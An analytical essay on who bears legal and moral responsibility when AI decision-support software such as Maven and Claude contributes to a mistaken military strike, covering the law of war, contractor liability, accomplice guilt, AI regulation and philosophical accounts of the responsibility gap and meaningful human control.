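A contract can oblige a developer to pass on what it knows about its model. Even without such a clause, someone may still have to answer when a strike hits the wrong building. The law of war places its main duties on the people who attack, regardless of who had the knowledge they needed. A supplier's liability, however, often depends on what it knows, because a company that knows less has less to warn about and is harder to convict as an accomplice.

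### The duty to verify a target

The central rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Under Article 52, they must presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not serving a military purpose. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. But the US Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions, so American military lawyers start from a similar duty.

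In a passage quoted by Banner and Backbone, that manual says the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons". They do not require a weapon to determine whether its own target is lawful. The same passage says a person's precautions "may be more significant" when the weapon has more sophisticated autonomous functions. This reasoning also applies to Maven, although it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. An officer who doesn't understand how a system reached its answer has more reason to check that answer.

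States usually define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances, at the time. Courts also judge commanders by what they could have known then. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, and the tribunal accepted that the facts as they appeared to him could justify his decision.

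In the invented example, the assistant read only the twenty newest reports and so mistook a road-repair crew for an air-defence unit. If a contractor close at hand knew about that limit, the better argument is that the information was available to the commander, because an officer could have got it by asking. The defence that only the summary was available that night is weaker. Palantir has cleared staff at Centcom's headquarters, and finding out what Maven checks would probably have taken one conversation. It would be harder to find out why Claude describes vehicles as it does, because Anthropic's engineers might not know either. The feasible precaution would then be to look at other evidence, such as a new image, or to avoid using the model for tasks where its mistakes are hard to spot.

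Feasibility also depends on when someone could have acted. A check that is impossible ten minutes before a launch may be easy six months earlier, while the military is buying the software. But Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide upon attacks, and a procurement officer probably does neither.

A headquarters can create its own shortage of time. Banner and Backbone, citing The Intercept, reports that one Maven exercise in 2024 had a goal of 1,000 decisions on targets per hour, which gave each operator 72 seconds per decision. A command that chose this pace can't easily argue that circumstances prevented a longer review, unless the enemy was forcing the pace.

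The presumption about schools has a weakness too, because it applies only if somebody has a doubt. Pentagon investigators reportedly found "high confidence throughout" the chain of about three dozen people behind the Minab strike. If they all relied on the same wrong database entry, nobody had a doubt to trigger the presumption.

### The state and the commander

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if nobody identifies the person who made the mistake. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the acts of soldiers and officials count as acts of the state, even when they exceed their orders. The analyst who recorded the changes at the Minab school in 2019 and the commander who approved the target both worked for the United States, so the US government would struggle to argue that the information was unavailable to it.

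The articles treat a private company's conduct as the state's if, for example, the company acts on the state's instructions, but they do not settle whether a government also "knows" whatever the company's engineers know. Lawyers also disagree about honest mistakes. Some hold that a state breaks no rule if its forces took every feasible precaution, while others think that deliberately aiming at a building that turns out to be civilian is a breach in itself. Only a court with jurisdiction could rule on either point, and the United States does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

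Criminal guilt is individual. A commander who approves a strike takes part in it directly, but is guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians only if he or she had a guilty state of mind. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that recklessness could be enough for this crime but negligence could not. The UN mission's finding that the failure at Minab "went beyond negligence" is therefore legally important. According to Banner and Backbone, legal scholars writing in Just Security think some of the reported evidence may support an inference that at least one person knowingly relied on data years out of date. That person would be much closer to recklessness than an officer who trusted Maven's ranking.

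Command responsibility is a separate basis for guilt, and people often apply it too broadly when discussing AI. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew, or should have known, about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This requires that a subordinate committed a crime. Software can't commit one, and an analyst who honestly trusts a wrong summary hasn't either, so the commander may not be liable under this rule.

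The rule would fit better if staff were recklessly approving targets without opening the evidence and the commander had signs of it. Maven's records could supply those signs. If a weekly report showed a commander that operators dismissed 95 percent of warnings about old data within five seconds, the commander could no longer claim to have had no reason to ask. Better logs may therefore expose senior officers to more liability, which gives them a motive not to want the logs.

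### Whether targeting software needs a weapons review

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Article 36 does not bind the United States, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Lawyers reviewed the Tomahawk missile long ago, but it is unsettled whether software that proposes targets for it also needs a review.

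The main argument against legal review of targeting software is that the category would have no limit. Officers also choose targets with maps, radios and spreadsheets, which get no legal review. The argument for review rests on what the software does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. Maven only partly fits that description because, as its operators describe it, a person makes the selection. But a ranked target list affects who gets attacked far more than a radio does. A sensible rule would cover software whose output is used in the case for a particular strike and exclude a tool that counts late cargo flights.

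A review would give the state an occasion to demand what only the developer has. Lawyers would need test results from the developer and examples from the integrator to judge whether a summarising function tends to leave out signs of civilians. But reviewers examine a fixed product, and Maven's users build their own tools and can choose between models, so a review could soon be out of date. The lawyers would have to approve limits within which users can make changes, and say which changes need another review.

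### What a supplier has to tell the government

American law protects military contractors from many lawsuits over faulty equipment. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided five to four in 1988. David Boyle, the co-pilot of a Marine helicopter, survived a training crash off the Virginia coast but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, partly because the escape hatch opened outward, against the water pressure.

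According to the summary in U.S. Reports, the official record of Supreme Court decisions, a supplier of military equipment cannot be held liable under state law for design defects if three conditions are met. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers in using the equipment that it knew about and the government did not. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1993) repeated the Supreme Court's reason for the last condition. Without it, a manufacturer would have an incentive to keep quiet, because a warning might lose it the contract, while silence would not make it liable if the other two conditions were met.

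A language model does not easily meet the first condition. The court in *Boyle* reasoned that when an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government cannot be said to have a significant interest in which way their hatches open. A general-purpose model is much like a stock helicopter, because the developer decided how to train it and the Pentagon chose it from a short list. Claude Gov was closer to a custom product, but Anthropic still made the design choices. Palantir would have a better claim to the defence for any Maven function whose design the Pentagon had approved in detail.

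The warning condition raises the problem of divided knowledge. In the invented case of the assistant that shortened map references, the developer knew that its model rounds numbers when told to, but did not know that anyone was giving it coordinates. The military unit knew about the coordinates but not about the rounding. Only someone who knew both facts could have recognised the danger.

Read literally, the condition favours the developer, which knew of no danger in this use. A judge who considered the condition's purpose might require more, because the defence exists to protect choices that an official has actually weighed, and no official could weigh a tendency that the developer had not disclosed. A general warning that the model can make mistakes would not help much, but a warning that it may shorten figures when asked for readable text would have let an officer consider that it might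 shorten map references.

The condition also covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a company can lose this protection for hiding a danger but not for failing to look for one. A developer with no access to logs will discover few faults in military use and so have few to report. OpenAI says its cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", so it may learn of dangers that it must disclose to qualify for the protection. The rule gives suppliers a small incentive to stay ignorant, though a company that finds a fault and reports it satisfies the condition without any argument about what it knew.

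Anthropic had already given one such warning, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The Pentagon objected to the contractual ban that came with the warning, but the warning itself is the kind of statement the third condition requires. It would be of little use in a dispute about a misleading summary, because that is a different danger.

The defence may also protect government contractors outside the military. LSU Law notes that the Supreme Court has hinted at this but has never ruled on it. A ruling would affect whether a developer could use the defence if its model misled a civilian agency such as the CDC.

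A court would probably dismiss a lawsuit by civilians harmed in a war before considering the three conditions. On July 3, 1988, six days after the *Boyle* decision, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised air-defence system. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. Relatives sued the US government and the makers of Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims because the law preserves the government's immunity for combat in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the suppliers. As a result, no court examined what the companies had known or told the Navy. Judges have since argued over how far the protection applies when a contractor does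 something the military has not authorised. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

### Supplying the means for a crime

A person who helps someone else commit a war crime can be guilty as an accomplice. The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies, so a case would have to name an executive or an engineer. The Rome Statute requires that an accomplice acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which is hard to prove against a supplier whose purpose was to make money. Other international courts have generally required less. In those courts, it can be enough that the assistance had a substantial effect on the crime and that the accomplice knew it would help.

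In the old cases, guilt depended on what the accused knew and could influence. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to the SS and he knew that the SS was using it to kill people. The gas also had an ordinary use against insects, so the sale alone did not prove guilt. The court acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician at the firm, who had no influence over the deliveries.

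A developer that can't read its customer's prompts is in a very different position from Tesch. An Anthropic employee who read in the newspapers that Claude was helping with target lists in Iran would have learned that it was being used in a war, which is not in itself a crime. And if the people who chose the target had made an honest mistake, there would be no crime to be an accomplice to.

Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of harm, but that August the Guardian published a specific allegation. A supplier that changes nothing after such a report will find it harder to plead ignorance later. Refusing to open the customer's files may not protect a host, because some legal systems treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it. The host therefore has a legal reason to investigate, but usually only after someone else has discovered the problem.

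### Where the newer rules stop

Legislators and diplomats have written rules specifically for AI and autonomous weapons, but most of these rules do not cover software that proposes a target and waits for a person to decide.

The Pentagon's main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Its glossary lists pointing out possible targets to an operator as a function of a semi-autonomous weapon, so one could argue that Maven and a missile together make up such a weapon. But the directive does not clearly cover Maven alone, and it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the special approval by senior officials that most autonomous weapons need.

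On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11 ordered an update to the text within 90 days, by September 3, and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people routinely use different terms for autonomous weapons interchangeably. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version since. The latest revision listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* is from January 2023.

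Other armed forces use equally vague terms. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, compares the American standard with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A lawyer would struggle to derive from any of these phrases a minimum time per target or a rule about which documents the approving officer must be able to open.

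The European Union's AI Act comes closest to dealing with divided knowledge, but Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits. For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the system's provider and its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. A company that built a recruitment tool on a language model would therefore have a legal right to know the model's weaknesses, but it would have to negotiate for that information if it built a targeting tool on the same model. The exclusion matters less when the developer also sells the model to European civilians, because the documentation then already exists and a defence ministry can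 ask for a copy.

Even the civilian rules may miss whoever assembles the software around someone else's model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the Act's roles, such as provider and deployer, don't clearly fit that party. They tested whether a small model could find nine flaws planted in a program. It found all nine inside a purpose-built set of tools, but without the handmade parts it found none by the strictest measure. Most of the ability came from the surrounding software, which a regulator who tested only the model would not have examined.

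They conclude that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. This builds on earlier research about an "accountability horizon", in which each company in a chain sees its immediate neighbours and little beyond them. In Maven's case, the duty would fall first on Palantir. The principle is harder to apply when control, influence and foresight are split between different parties. The military controls how Maven is used, Palantir and the users who build tools shape what it does, and a developer may be the only one able to foresee how its next model will behave. The evidence also comes from computer security, where testers can count the flaws a system finds. Nobody has run a similar test on a targeting platform.

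In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, met in Geneva for a week. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations on international rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The parties decide by consensus, so any one opponent could have blocked a treaty.

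The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding text was still possible. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. It noted that 163 states had voted to support negotiations in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee the month before.

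Even a strong treaty against unsupervised weapons would not have covered Maven. The UN description under discussion covers a system that identifies, selects and engages a target without intervention by a human operator, whereas in Maven a person approves each strike. Such a treaty would not have given a Centcom officer any more time or evidence. The American position that existing law is enough has some merit here, since Article 57 already applies to everyone who uses Maven. But the existing duty depends on what is feasible, and a state can make checks less feasible by cutting staff and raising the pace. A rule with a fixed minimum, such as a recent image for every target, would apply regardless of staffing or pace.

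### Many hands and a missing owner

In 1980, well before language models existed, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the moral side of this problem, which he named "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it becomes hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each official by their contribution and their excuses. Ignorance counts as an excuse only if it was not the official's own fault. He rejected blaming the person at the top, who may have had little to do with the result, and blaming the organisation as a whole, which lets each member off lightly.

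Thompson's approach works fairly well for the three dozen people behind Minab. An investigator could ask each of them what they had seen, what they could have found out and whether they had a duty to pass it on. The investigator might find many small faults, none of which seems serious enough for the deaths of more than a hundred children. Under his method, the shares of blame need not match the size of the harm.

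Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in 2004. In his view, people are fairly responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing enough to predict what will happen. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for defects and the operator answers for misuse. But a machine that learns can act on rules that neither of them wrote or can read. If it then does harm, blaming either would be unjust, so nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias called this the "responsibility gap". Drinkall notes that the idea has since entered the debate about military decision-support systems, where people worry that sharing a decision between humans and software will obscure who made it.

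Matthias's argument about a responsibility gap applies to Claude only in part. He was most concerned with machines that keep learning after delivery, but a deployed copy of Claude does not change through use. The argument still applies to Claude's opacity, since even long testing may not show how the model will handle an unusual report. But many of the faults in the chain are not opaque. For example, someone typed in the search limit of twenty reports, and anyone with access could have read it. Calling the consequences of that limit a responsibility gap would excuse people whose real problem was that nobody had told them about it.

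Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, was worried about the opposite mistake, in which an investigation quickly blames the wrong person. Her 2019 article calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Official accounts stressed the operators' errors, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed only that a valve had received the order to close, and the valve was stuck open.

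An officer who reads a confident one-page brief is in a similar position. If the strike goes wrong, the log will contain the officer's name and the time of approval, which makes the officer the easiest person to find. The search limit would be in a settings file that the investigators may never request. Palantir's statement that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets accurately describes the procedure, but it also directs attention to the person who knows least about the software. Elish's argument does not show that operators are always innocent, because an officer who dismissed a clear warning deserves blame even if someone else designed the screen badly.

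### Testing human control on a commander's approval

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. They wanted a definition that does not depend on whether a person presses a button.

The "tracking" condition requires the system's behaviour to change when the facts change in ways that matter to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones. The "tracing" condition requires that it be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

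The commander approves a strike on the six vehicles after reading a machine-written summary. The commander's reasons are good, since an honest report about a road-repair crew would have stopped the strike. But the system responds to that fact only if the report is among the twenty newest. If the report had arrived a day later, it would have made the list, and the summary would probably have changed. Tracking fails here even though a human approved the strike, because whether the crew lived or died depended on the order in which reports arrived, which has no moral importance.

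Tracing depends on whether anyone had both the understanding and the moral awareness. The table uses plausible assumptions for details the invented case leaves open.

| Person | Knew about the limit of twenty | Knew the answer could support a strike | Could have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of the assistant | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes, by changing the setting |
| Palantir engineer | Could have looked it up | Probably | Yes, by warning users |
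| Anthropic engineer | No | No | No |
| Analyst | No | Yes | Yes, by searching elsewhere |
| Commander | No | Yes | Yes, by refusing or asking for more |

The people who best understood the purpose did not know about the limit, which may have been set by someone who did not know the purpose. Together they had everything that tracing requires, but at least one person must have all of it. A sentence on the commander's page saying that each search reads only the twenty newest reports would have brought the commander much closer to meeting that condition. It would not have fixed tracking, which required removing the limit or making the assistant search for contrary evidence.

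The tracing condition can be too easy to satisfy on paper. A general might attend a two-hour briefing on Maven's limits and sign a statement accepting responsibility for its effects. An investigator could then trace every later error to the general, who may have understood very little about the tools in use at the time. How much understanding is enough remains a matter of judgement.

### Answering for the choice to use the system

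Some people think the responsibility gap is an illusion. They argue that whoever uses a system without understanding it has made a choice and can answer for it, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake, just as the owner of a dangerous dog can be responsible for a bite without knowing whom it would bite. On this view, a military that buys a language model accepts its opacity as a risk, and buyers who knew they could not foresee its mistakes can be blamed for going ahead anyway.

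*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) supports this view with a mathematical argument about filters on language models. If a model can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and let through every permitted one only if some procedure can always decide whether a text is forbidden. No such procedure exists for an idealised rule about what a text would lead a reader to do. Better engineering therefore can't produce a perfect filter for every rule people might want. The proof gives no error rate, so it does not show that filters are useless in practice.

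The paper argues that neither a promise of perfection nor proof of its impossibility relieves anyone of moral responsibility. An official can't rely on a supplier's general guarantee of safety, because no such guarantee could have been true. Nor can the official excuse errors as inevitable, because somebody still decided how many to accept and who would check for them. Amer and colleagues add that a token approval step is not responsible oversight. Accountable people need the information, time and authority to challenge a result or suspend the system.

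This reply is convincing about the state, which bought the software, set the pace and can pay compensation. It is also fairly convincing about senior officials who expanded Maven while cutting the staff who test systems and work to prevent civilian harm. They did not need to understand neural networks to see that fewer people would be checking more targets.

It is weaker for the officer at the end of the chain, who did not choose Maven and may have heard that it flagged old data. That officer could refuse a particular strike, but refusing to use the system would probably have meant disobeying orders. Many people also share the decision to field a system. At the Pentagon, one office funded Maven, another supplied its detectors, and a deputy secretary made it permanent, so Thompson's problem recurs at a higher level. Accepting a known risk is also different in kind from knowingly attacking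 a school, and less grave. If people answer only for accepting the risk, the families of the dead may feel that nobody has answered for the attack itself.

A commander who rejected Maven and then missed a missile launcher that it would have found could also be responsible for the resulting deaths. The fair test is therefore whether the people who fielded the system took reasonable steps to learn its limits and told its users what they learned. Investigators could apply that test only if they knew who accepted the system and on what evidence.
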